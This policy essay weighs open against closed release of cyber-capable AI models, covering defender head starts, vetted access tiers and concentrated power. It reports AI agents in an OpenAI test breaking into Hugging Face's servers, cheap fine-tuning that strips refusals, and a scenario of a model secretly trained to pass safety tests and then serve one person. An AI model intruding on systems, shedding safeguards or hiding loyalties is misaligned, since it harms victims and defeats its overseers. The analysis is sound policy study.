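Publishing a fix can also endanger users who haven't installed it, because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. By convention, researchers publish a flaw's details 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after the patch. That used to give most users enough time, since turning a known flaw into a working attack took skill and effort. Anthropic warns that models like Mythos Preview make this much faster and cheaper. In the trial described earlier, GLM-5.3-Flash built working attacks on two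 known Chrome flaws for about $20. Users had four months to install a fix released in April before attackers could download such a model, but about two weeks to install one released in mid-August.

The number of flaws also matters. Suppose a product has five serious flaws and an attacker can break in through any one of them. If each has a 69 per cent chance of being fixed, independently of the others, the chance that all five are fixed is only about 15 per cent. But many attacks need several flaws in a chain. If an attack needs three particular flaws, fixing any one of them blocks it, and the chance that at least one is fixed is about 97 per cent. Fixing the same share of flaws can therefore leave one system almost as exposed as before and make another fairly safe.

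Defenders can also use the time for measures that don't depend on finding every flaw. Peter Haigh of the NCSC advises organisations to put fewer systems on the internet, protect administrators' accounts, keep tested backups and watch continuously for intruders, according to Help Net Security. He wants them to install patches within hours, not days, and to replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that they can't patch or monitor. A company can do much of this without access to a closed model, though its managers may not agree to pay for the work until they know that a dangerous model is coming.

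### Does wide access favour attack or defence?

The case for a head start depends on defenders doing better when they get a tool first. Supporters of open release reply that defenders do best when everyone has it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that spreading knowledge tends to help defenders when attackers would have learned it anyway and when defenders can put an adequate defence in place. They think that publishing software flaws often meets these conditions, but they warn against assuming that publishing AI research does.

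The July 2026 letter published by Nvidia argues that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers so that they can "detect, simulate, and respond to emerging threats". It adds that open models let many teams find and repair flaws. In a reply published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei agrees with much of the letter but denies that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more.

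#### Software

The Glasswing results partly support the signatories. Review and repair are now the slow steps, and a company that can scan its own code uses its own staff for both. Wider access therefore speeds up repair in companies with security staff. It does less for volunteer maintainers, who receive more reports but no extra help.

But open release gives attackers the tool on the same day as defenders, and attackers have less to do. An attacker must find a usable flaw and write the exploit, while a defender must find the flaw, design a fix, test it and persuade users to install it. If the defender's work takes months, simultaneous access favours the attacker until most of the repairs are done. The signatories' argument is stronger once attackers have an equal model. It also supports wide access for defenders more clearly than downloadable weights, since a closed service can give the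 defenders it admits comparable capabilities.

Toner also considers the argument that defenders who always have the newest model can beat attackers using last year's. She thinks this can work to some extent in some cases. But even the best defensive model can't help an organisation that hasn't installed it or acted on its findings.

#### Biology

Amodei argues mainly from biology, where his case is stronger. He fears that a capable model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines. Regulators approved the first of those vaccines within a year, but vaccinating most of the world took much longer.

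A partial defence is also less useful in biology. If programmers fix a third of the flaws in a piece of software in five months, those flaws are gone, but a vaccine that takes three years to develop and distribute protects nobody after five months. Other biological defences are quicker or can help before they are complete. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring for outbreaks. She also favours treatments that work against many pathogens. Scientists can develop these treatments before anyone knows what an attacker will make.

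People can start building biological defences early if they act on forecasts. In 2025, Toner judged that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were close to doing so. Anyone who started work then has had much longer than five months.

How much of that buffer is left is uncertain. The laboratory trial described earlier, by Hong and colleagues (February 2026), found no benefit to novices from language models on its main outcome. If its two groups were about equal in size, only four people with language models completed the core tasks, compared with five who had the internet alone. With numbers that small, the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate.

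The participants also used models from mid-2025, so the result doesn't show the limits of what later models can do. For example, GLM-5.2 failed to take over any target in one of Anthropic's exploit tests, but GLM-5.3 succeeded two months later. Because the trial tested novices, it provides little evidence about how much a trained biologist might gain. It does suggest that practical laboratory work was still a serious obstacle for amateurs in 2025, so defenders in biology may have had more time than defenders of software.

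### What happened after GLM-5.3's release

On the public evidence, predictions of immediate disaster after GLM-5.3's release were wrong. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who follows open models, observed in October 2026 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. That is mildly reassuring, but the model had been available for less than two months, and attacks with an open model are hard to trace when no developer can see the requests.

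Britain's NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September, the month after Z.ai published the weights. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* describes attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI model run ordinary hacking tools, study the results and adjust its next attempt. Some victims lost service or had their systems compromised.

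The timing fits the use of GLM-5.3, but the other details fit less well. According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited known weaknesses, and the tools gave them no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. Attackers relying on GLM-5.3's unusual skill at building exploits would probably have used more new flaws. The attackers could also have run these frameworks with many other models.

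The most prominent later case is an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and pensions to millions of people in Britain. Staff detected it on the night of 26 November and took some services offline, but payments continued. Two days later the department confirmed that the attack was deliberate but said it had found no evidence of compromised personal data (Pylas, 2026, *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*).

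On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the "speed and nature" of the activity indicated the use of AI tools, according to Daily Sabah's *Cyberattack on UK's pensions department 'enabled' by AI*. Engadget then called the incident an AI-powered hack, which overstates the evidence. The investigation was unfinished, and the government had not publicly identified the attackers or their tools. The attack may have involved an open model, a closed one or none, so it isn't yet evidence for either kind of release.

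The NCSC's findings suggest that defenders may have better uses for a head start than finding new flaws. VulnCheck tracked 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it credits Anthropic with finding, and knew of attackers exploiting only two. Early repair may have kept that number low, or attackers may have had easier ways in. If attackers mostly use weaknesses defenders already know about, an organisation with five months to prepare should probably install the fixes it already has before it looks for new flaws.

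## What harm does closing a model do?

The defenders Anthropic chose gained the most from Project Glasswing. Everyone else went without Claude Mythos Preview for months. Closing a model also makes it harder for outsiders to check how the model behaves, and it gives whoever controls access power over the people who need the model. In the formula from the second section, lost use and lost scrutiny are part of e, which adds up every month, and this power is part of C.

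### Legitimate users who are shut out

In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the company that hosts most of the open models people download. Its security team first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions using leading closed models through their commercial services. The services blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The disclosure doesn't name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a news summary, identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

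The team switched to GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had published a month earlier, and ran it on the company's own machines. They used it to reconstruct the intrusion in hours, work that usually takes days. The attacker's data and the stolen credentials also stayed inside the company.

Two people quoted in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) drew a broad lesson from this episode. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that open models "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission". David Sacks said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Hugging Face was more cautious in its own disclosure. It advised defenders to have a capable open model ready before an attack, and added that the episode is no argument against safeguards on closed models.

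The cautious reading fits the evidence better. The refusals seem to have done the team little harm, because it had a substitute. Without one, the team might have lost days while nobody knew how far the intruder had got. But GLM-5.2 was useful here because it refuses very little, which also makes it dangerous.

The case was also unusual. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the intruders were its own models, running in an internal test with reduced safeguards, so the case is poor evidence about how well safeguards hold back ordinary attackers. The analysis was already under way when OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders.

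#### Defenders outside the chosen group

Most defenders couldn't get Mythos Preview at all in the spring. By late April, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had it, but senior European banking and regulatory sources knew of no European institution that did, according to CNA's *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*. Some banks without access asked whether JPMorgan had gained an unfair advantage.

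In May the European Central Bank called eurozone lenders to a special meeting and urged the American banks there to share what they had learned. Frank Elderson, who helps to lead its banking supervision, called the lack of access to Mythos "unfortunate" but no excuse for inaction, according to The Irish Times' *ECB summons banks to urge them to fix flaws* (2026). He most wanted banks to patch faster, which didn't require the model. Even Christian Sewing, who runs Deutsche Bank, thought it was right to limit access for now.

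Organisations excluded from a closed model still benefit when partners fix widely used software. The harm to them is greatest for software that only they run, because nobody else will scan it for them.

The usual reply to complaints about exclusion is that a developer can widen vetted access without publishing the weights. Anthropic has done this in several steps:

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access to a Mythos-class model for security work |
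|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 partners, mostly American |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries |
| 21 August | Business customers, for scans of their own code |
| 6 October | Security teams that pass vetting, in three tiers |
| 8 October | Open-source projects, through free scans |

The June group included organisations in Germany, France, India, Japan and South Korea, as well as the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries*. A few large institutions got access quickly, but Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the best cyber tools. If the number is 200,000, the first two rounds reached about one in a thousand of them.

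Anthropic opened Mythos-class models to applications from ordinary security teams six months after the launch of Glasswing (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). By then, anyone had been able to download GLM-5.3 for more than five weeks. These teams got direct access after the head start in exploit-building had ended. Some had already been given looser filters on Anthropic's weaker models, which they needed because, as the company admits, its public models "block most cyber work".

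The August step may be easier to extend to large numbers of people. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanner that runs Mythos 5 in the background and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches. The customer never gives the model instructions, so a dishonest customer can't ask it for an exploit. He could still find flaws in someone else's code, so Anthropic has to make sure that customers scan only their own. In October, Anthropic (2026) announced free scans for open-source projects, which extend the same kind of help to volunteers.

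A scanner wouldn't have helped Hugging Face read its attack log, but the lowest October tier covers that kind of investigation. Anthropic aims to answer applications for this tier within a few days, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Hugging Face's intruders moved through several of its systems in one weekend, so a company would have to enrol before an attack to have access in time.

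Anthropic also tested how the tiers affect Claude Opus 5.5 on a benchmark of multistage attacks. The public safeguards blocked all 50 trials at the first prompt. In the lowest tier, which is supposed to stop most attacks like these, 46 trials hit a block at some point and four succeeded. In the middle tier, which is for authorised attack testing, none hit a block and the model completed 34. The benchmark doesn't measure how often the lowest tier blocks an honest investigator, which would be more useful for defenders to know.

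Wider access to a closed model makes closing it easier to justify, because it reduces the harm to legitimate users. In the worked example, if that harm were halved, closing could let through up to about 74 per cent of misuse and still be worthwhile, compared with about 59 per cent otherwise. Some of this gain would disappear if the new accounts let more misuse through.

### Less outside scrutiny

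Closing a model restricts some safety research methods more than others. Researchers only need to send requests and read the replies to test whether a model gives dangerous answers or how easily people can jailbreak it. A developer can also turn off the filters for approved testers, as OpenAI did for AISI's simulated attacks.

Other research needs access to the inside of the model. Interpretability researchers study how a model arrives at its answers by recording the numbers that pass through the network, and often by changing them to see what happens. Other researchers need to train the model further to find out whether this removes its refusals or brings out an ability that ordinary tests missed. A developer could offer all this through a supervised service, but the developer would then choose the researchers and see every experiment.

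Access to a model's weights also lets other people repeat an experiment. A developer can change or retire a hosted model, and after that nobody can check results obtained with it. A researcher also can't be sure that a hosted service treats her like any other customer. Konwinski writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that Anthropic had a policy that could secretly degrade answers to users who seemed to be training a competing model, and that the company reversed it after researchers objected. If he is right, a researcher studying distillation at that time could have mistaken the policy's effects for the model's own behavior.

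Open weights avoid these problems and let auditors look for backdoors before anyone relies on a model, as AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues. But much safety research uses small models, which stay available when a developer closes its largest model. The research most at risk is on abilities that only the largest models have, and those abilities are often the dangerous ones.

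The inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion is an example of supervised access. Two people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They wanted to know what particular agents had done during one week in July. Published weights would have helped little, because the evidence was in OpenAI's records.

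The investigators took no payment, but their remit excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, and how OpenAI ran its investigation. OpenAI could also have refused them access. Supervised access would be a better substitute for open weights if outsiders had a right to it and a say in what they examined.

#### The open-weight paradox

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), written by an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access may reduce visibility into how people use AI more than it reduces risk. When access closes and people have no governed alternative, such as subsidised use of a monitored service, they turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud companies and suppliers outside Western regulation, where almost nobody can audit their activity.

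His evidence is mostly about restrictions other than withholding a model's weights. Smugglers got at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips past American export controls between October 2024 and May 2025. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent suspected or knew that employees were using AI tools their employers had banned. Both findings show that people evade restrictions, but an employee who secretly uses a public chatbot hides this only from his employer, since the chatbot's developer can still see what he asks.

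Hugging Face is a better example than any of these. Its investigators were able to move their work from monitored American services to a Chinese model on private machines only because a good enough open model existed. In April, a bank without access to Mythos Preview could not get the same exploit-building ability elsewhere. Gomes's argument is therefore weak during a monopoly but becomes much stronger once the monopoly ends.

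Whether closing a model makes its use easier to monitor also depends on how many organisations the closed service admits. Suppose 1,000 organisations want a model. If the developer published it, 600 would use it through hosting companies that watch for abuse, and 400 would run it privately. If the developer instead closes the model and admits 500, the other 500 might use a rival's open model in the same proportions, with 300 going through hosting companies and 200 running it privately. The developer and the hosting companies could then monitor 800 organisations, up from 600. But if the developer admits only 50 and the rest run the rival's model privately, only those 50 can be monitored.

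Gomes also points out that closed models can be tampered with. In one experiment, researchers undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents. This is a good reason to control fine-tuning services but a weaker reason to publish weights, because a developer can screen the examples customers upload or withdraw the service, and can do neither once people have the weights.

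Gomes's own solution is to put the controls into AI chips. Tamper-resistant hardware would log large training runs, report regularly to an authority, and tie the most capable models to approved installations. He accepts that older chips without these features would stay in use for years. A more basic problem is that not everyone could download and run a model tied to approved installations. For the most dangerous models, his proposal therefore looks a lot like closed release, with someone other than the developer controlling access.

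### Concentrated power

The milder worry about power is dependence. The AI Frontiers essay warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies rent essential tools from a few companies and can't inspect or adapt them. Konwinski fears that scientists will need a private company's permission to use the best models.

*Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026) compares AI customers to farmers who bought tractors and found that the manufacturer still controlled the software. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, thinks the "harness", the software that determines what a model can access, remember and do, locks customers in more than the model itself does. If he is right, publishing a model's weights won't free customers whose records and routines are inside one company's harness. He advises keeping a second model ready, which is an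 easy precaution and similar to what Hugging Face concluded.

He also argues that a developer's power to cut people off protects nobody, because it applies only to the developer's customers, and the dangerous people were never customers. That is true of criminals who can download an equally good model, but until they can, they have to go through the developer's service. For example, the group that reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor was using Anthropic's service, so Anthropic could shut it out.

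Many people on both sides of this debate have money at stake. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* sets out several of their interests. Nvidia has more customers when there are many small builders, and Meta's free Llama models undercut closed rivals without hurting its advertising business. Anthropic's preferred remedies, such as chip controls and compulsory safety tests, favour companies that already have the computing power. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, but it signed the July letter supporting open weights, which defends distillation. Statements against a speaker's interest are more informative. Examples include Hugging Face's defence of safeguards on closed models and Anthropic's admission about how much legitimate work its filters block.

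#### How sole control could lead to a seizure of power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines a much graver danger, that AI could let a small group seize a country. A takeover has always required help from many people, including soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom can refuse or expose the plan. AI that could do their jobs would remove this protection.

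The danger is that a small group would control systems better than anyone else's. It would use them for planning, hacking and persuasion, and later perhaps for policing and fighting. Because the group would need few human helpers, few people would be in a position to stop it. Its opponents would have no equal systems to help them discover what it was planning or defend themselves.

The developer's leaders could keep the strongest version of a model for themselves, without filters, and use it against competitors or officials. An insider could secretly train a model to pass its safety tests and then obey him once an army relied on it. A head of government could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obeyed only him. He could also take control of who may use a private developer's model, and the June export order is an uncomfortable precedent for that.

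Davidson and his co-authors have in mind systems more broadly capable than people. Sole control of Mythos Preview might have let someone spy on opponents or sabotage their networks, but the model couldn't have replaced an army. The risk from a monopoly therefore depends heavily on what the model can do, and could grow quickly as models improve.

Publishing the weights would be one way to break such a monopoly, but it wouldn't give everyone equal power. Two groups with the same model have very different power if one can run ten copies and the other a million. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15 per cent. Open weights would let an opposition party check its own computers for flaws, but it still couldn't put in as many hours of work as a government. Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded open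 research project would not match the largest companies' budgets.

Governments can also supervise a few companies more easily than thousands of people with private copies. Davidson and his co-authors recommend rules against misuse that also bind a developer's leaders, audits for secret loyalties, and sharing the best systems among several independent parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. A developer can accept all of these measures and still keep its weights private.

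But companies that are easy to supervise are also easy to commandeer. Supervision reduces the danger only if courts, legislators or rival parties can restrain the supervisor. Having several closed developers share the lead offers some protection, because someone who captures one of them doesn't control the others.

As the example of a captured gate showed, a stronger and longer monopoly lets a gate prevent more misuse but also makes its holder more dangerous. Power can also build up without any capture, which the worked example left out by fixing C at 5 units however long the monopoly lasted. Suppose instead that the harm from concentrated control starts at zero and grows by a quarter of a unit a month, as customers become dependent and alternatives disappear. Closing still gains 5 units a month on everything else, so after T months its net benefit is

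5T − T²/8

That is about 22 units after 5 months. It peaks at 50 after 20 months and falls to zero after 40.

The leads measured in 2026 were well short of 20 months, so by these invented numbers the danger of concentrated power wouldn't yet justify publishing a dangerous model. But a developer keeps its customers and influence if it has released something better by the time an open model catches up with its last product. A company that holds one short lead after another could therefore hold power for 40 months, even if none of its monopolies lasted a year.

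## What can a developer do when only some of the conditions hold?

A developer can vet users, leave one ability out of the public version or publish the weights later. These options fall between publishing a dangerous model and withholding it from everyone, and the best one depends on which condition fails.

| What fails | Choice that then makes sense | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, because an equally capable open model is already public | Publish, or sell the model with light filters | Attackers can use the other model, so closing this one mostly deprives defenders |
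| Monopoly, because closed rivals have the capability | Keep the weights private and agree on minimum safeguards with the rivals | Publishing would end the shared lead, and attackers will go to the weakest service |
| The gate is easy to get past | Offer the dangerous ability to a few vetted users, or to nobody | Fewer people can attack the gate, and the developer can widen access later |
| The rules of access may not last | Keep the weights private, admit defenders at once and put the rules under outside review | A short-lived gate helps only people who act while it holds |
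| Concentrated control does too much harm | Share the full model among several independent organisations and publish a version without the dangerous ability | Nobody has sole control, and attackers still lack the worst ability |

A developer should check the first row before the others, because restricting access to a model prevents little harm if criminals can already download another with the same dangerous ability.

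### gpt-oss and the moving baseline

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, after delaying the release for more safety tests. It trained the model to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions, to see how dangerous other people could make it. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models, open or closed, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

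OpenAI was right to test gpt-oss in its most dangerous form, because hundreds of versions without the safeguards have appeared since. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) put downloads of the larger gpt-oss model at over 3 million a month. They knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported this kind of test before release.

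The comparison with other models is the weak part, and Özcan and colleagues call it a moving target. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it scores 60 on some biology test, the best open model scores 45, and every developer will openly release a model that scores up to 4 points above the best open one. The next four releases could then score 49, 53, 57 and 61. The fourth would be dangerous, yet its developer could truthfully say that it added little to what was already public.

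Something like this could have happened after OpenAI released gpt-oss. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests, and any later developer could add all three companies' models to its baseline.

Including closed models in the baseline makes the test even easier to pass. A good gate keeps most attackers from using a closed model's dangerous abilities, so an open model with the same abilities could add a lot of risk. This may not have mattered much for gpt-oss, because other open models did about as well on the biology test described earlier. But Zhang notes that the best models on that test were within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so the baseline was already high.

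A fixed limit would solve the problem of the moving baseline. Developers could ask, for example, whether a model helps a novice much more than the models available in January 2025 did. But if only one developer followed this rule, it might withhold a model that adds nothing to what anyone can download. OpenAI's comparison is therefore reasonable for judging one release but a bad rule for a whole industry.

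### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published the weights on 28 August. The company said it had added two weeks of safety evaluation because of the model's advanced cyber abilities, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). During the delay, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments.

Two weeks is long enough to run many tests and warn the makers of widely used software. Z.ai claimed at the launch that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, some in the Linux kernel, and it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, Axios reports. But two weeks is too short for most repairs, since even the fastest defenders in the previous calculation would fix only about a tenth of their flaws in that time.

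Z.ai could also have used the delay to strengthen the model's refusals, but refusals offer little protection once people have the weights. Z.ai acknowledged at the launch that it could not control how people used or modified GLM-5.3.

The most useful thing a safety evaluation can do is stop a release. Z.ai had already said at launch that the weights would follow in two weeks (TechNode, 2026). It may have been willing to cancel, but announcing a date before the tests are finished pressures the testers to find nothing serious. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists scores on 16 benchmarks but no results from the safety evaluation, so outsiders can't judge how close the decision was.

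The card also says that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as training continued. Z.ai had deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks, so it must have expected some improvement. A developer in that position should decide before training which results would make it keep the weights private.

The licence also requires an organisation to pass a security review if it has more than $10 billion in annual revenue and wants to offer GLM-5.3 to others as a service. Such companies are already the easiest to supervise. The requirement doesn't cover a criminal who runs the model on rented computers, and a criminal would ignore it even if it did.

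By the reasoning in the table, Z.ai published too early. Its rivals' comparable models were closed, and no open model was as good at building exploits. At the repair speeds used earlier, three months of vetted access would have given defenders time to fix between 16 and 50 per cent of their flaws. Z.ai argues for openness on the grounds that small security teams need these tools too, but it could have given many of those teams access to a hosted service first.

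### GPT-6 Astra and splitting a model's abilities

OpenAI sells the public a version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses advanced cyber requests. Only a small group of testers can use the model's full cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Splitting a model this way means the developer has to vet far fewer people. Suppose a model has a million customers, and 20,000 of them do security work. If the developer restricted the whole model, it would have to vet all of its customers or turn most of them away. If it restricted only the advanced cyber abilities, it would have to vet at most 20,000, and the others could still use the model to translate contracts or write ordinary programs.

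This reduces e, the harm from shutting out legitimate users. If e fell by four-fifths in the worked example from the second section, closing the weights would be worthwhile even if about 83 per cent of misuse still got through, compared with 59 per cent before. But selling the model to a million people also lets more attackers test the filters, which raises the share of misuse that gets through. The split helps only if the reduction in e outweighs the harm from that extra misuse.

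A split made with filters also leaves the dangerous ability inside the public model. A universal jailbreak could unlock it, and a thief who stole the weights would get everything. The developer could avoid the jailbreak risk by training a separate public model that never learned the ability. It could even publish that model's weights if other people couldn't easily add the ability back.

### Building limits into open models

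Researchers have tried several ways to keep an open model harmless even after somebody modifies it. The first result in the table comes from *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), and the rest are reported by Casper and colleagues. A "step" is one small update to the model's weights during further training.

| Limit | How well it survives further training |
|---|---|
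| Trained refusals | Researchers removed them from a large Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing |
| Making a finished model forget dangerous knowledge | Often fails within dozens of steps, and the best methods last several hundred in outside tests |
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | Some models resist thousands of steps |

The designers of methods in the second row often report much better results than outside testers find. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so Casper and colleagues think it is unclear whether any of these limits is a meaningful barrier yet.

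A safeguard also has to be removed only once. If one skilled person uploads the modified model, a novice can download it without knowing how to remove the safeguard. Özcan and colleagues found thousands of such models on Hugging Face.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model limits misuse more than training the model to refuse, because someone would have to find suitable material and teach it to the model. Filtering the training data seems to work for whole fields of science, but not for narrow topics or for attitudes such as a willingness to refuse. The results also depend on the details of the filtering. One filter removed much of a model's knowledge of biological threats and used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training, though it also discarded many harmless documents. Another filter, tried on gpt-oss, was ineffective.

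A model can also use information that was left out of its training if a user supplies it. In one experiment, a model trained without material on biological threats answered questions about them well when researchers gave it a text containing the answers. An amateur who doesn't know which texts to look for would get less help from such a model than from one trained on the subject, but researchers haven't tested how large the difference is on realistic tasks.

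Nobody knows whether filtering can remove a model's dangerous hacking skills and keep the useful ones, so a developer worried about exploit-building can't yet rely on filtering to make open release safe.

### Tiered release

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that a model's openness should depend on how safe its developer can show it to be. Most models could stay open to everyone. For a model above some danger threshold that still has clear scientific value, the developer could let approved researchers download the weights, much as medical databases like UK Biobank give trusted users access to sensitive records. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a "sandbox", a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights.

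Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access, with regulators in charge instead of developers. The lowest tier, for learning, would offer open-weight models with deliberately limited abilities. The middle tier, for research and business, would have stricter identity checks for more capable models. The highest tier would be for frontier models, which vetted organisations could use only through a monitored service. A model's tier would depend on the most worrying of these factors: its capability, how independently it acts, the field it is meant for, and its purpose and safety record.

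Approved downloads are the riskiest part of such schemes, because one dishonest or careless recipient can release the model to everyone. If 500 laboratories have the weights and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 39 per cent. If the laboratories use a sandbox instead, someone who steals a password has access only until the developer cuts it off.

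A developer could also split a model between the user's computer and its own server. Casper and colleagues describe this as an intermediate step before full release that lets the developer watch for unexpected uses. But constant communication between the two parts slows the model, and attackers have easily reconstructed the part on the server when the model was small. Researchers don't yet know how much harder this is with large models.

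Any system of tiers also has to account for what people can get elsewhere, which Toh and Jain's four criteria don't include. Under their scheme, a new American model with the same hacking skills as GLM-5.3 could go into the highest tier even though anyone can download GLM-5.3. To avoid mostly restricting people who obey the rules, regulators would need to move a capability down a tier once it had spread.

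### Testing open and closed models alike

Dario Amodei has proposed compulsory safety tests that would exempt weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He thinks tests, not assumptions, should establish whether an open model adds risk. Anthropic accepts that such tests would be effective only if they were global. Amodei thinks China might agree to limited cooperation because biological attacks threaten it too.

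To treat open and closed models alike, a regulator has to test them differently. It can test a closed model with its filters on, because customers will use it that way. It should test an open model after trying to remove the safeguards and train the dangerous ability back in. Otherwise the result applies only to the original version, and Toh and Jain point out that nobody has to test modified versions before people use them.

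People may find better ways to use a model months after it is tested and released. The regulator can retest a closed model and order changes, but it can't withdraw an open one, so an open model should have to pass the test by a wider margin.

The decision is harder when the result is unclear. Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Few powerful models would pass if developers had to prove safety, but requiring regulators to prove danger would let some dangerous models through. One reasonable compromise is to make developers prove safety only before open release of the most capable models, because nobody can reverse an open release.

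### Waiting for the first serious harm

The writer Scott Alexander would not restrict open release for now. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he argues that the public hates preparing for disasters but reacts strongly after one, so safety advocates should use their political influence for early action only where waiting for a first, smaller disaster would be too late. He counts a takeover by superintelligent AI as one such case, because the AI would hide its intentions until it could win.

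He thinks criminal hacking is different. Attacks with open models might do billions of dollars of damage, and governments would then ban the models long before the internet collapsed. But defenders with their own open models might cope, and a ban would then be a mistake. He also values open models because they let people own their AI instead of depending on a company's permission.

Alexander's argument depends on early harms being small enough to serve as a warning. That assumption looks reasonable for hacking so far, since nobody has publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. But a government can't treat an early harm as a warning about open models unless investigators can tell that an open model was involved.

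The assumption is weaker for biology. Alexander notes that the median number of deaths in the non-state bioterrorism incidents listed on Wikipedia is zero. He expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so an early anthrax attack might kill two people instead of one. This reasoning fits anthrax, which he says doesn't scale. But a contagious virus could either die out or start an epidemic, with much less in between, so the first successful attack might be catastrophic.

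He acknowledges another problem, which he considers the strongest objection. Attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that none might happen between the small increase in danger and the large one. If noticeable attacks happen at random, a times a year on average, and that interval lasts w years, the chance of getting no warning is

e^(−aw)

With one noticeable attack every two years and an interval of one year, the chance of no warning is about 61 per cent. With five noticeable attacks a year, the chance is under 1 per cent. Alexander replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, but his evidence suggests that most attempts kill nobody. If there were five attempts a year and only one in five did noticeable harm, the chance of no warning would still be about 37 per cent.

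The ban he expects afterwards would only have to prevent the next, more dangerous release, but it would need to bind developers in China as well as the United States. Governments also sometimes act before a disaster. The American order that took Fable 5 offline in June followed a demonstrated bypass, with no publicly known attack.

Alexander's advice is about what safety advocates should campaign for, and it leaves a developer free to be more careful. OpenAI tested gpt-oss in its most dangerous form without needing to persuade the public first, and Z.ai could have delayed GLM-5.3 by three months without a change in the law.
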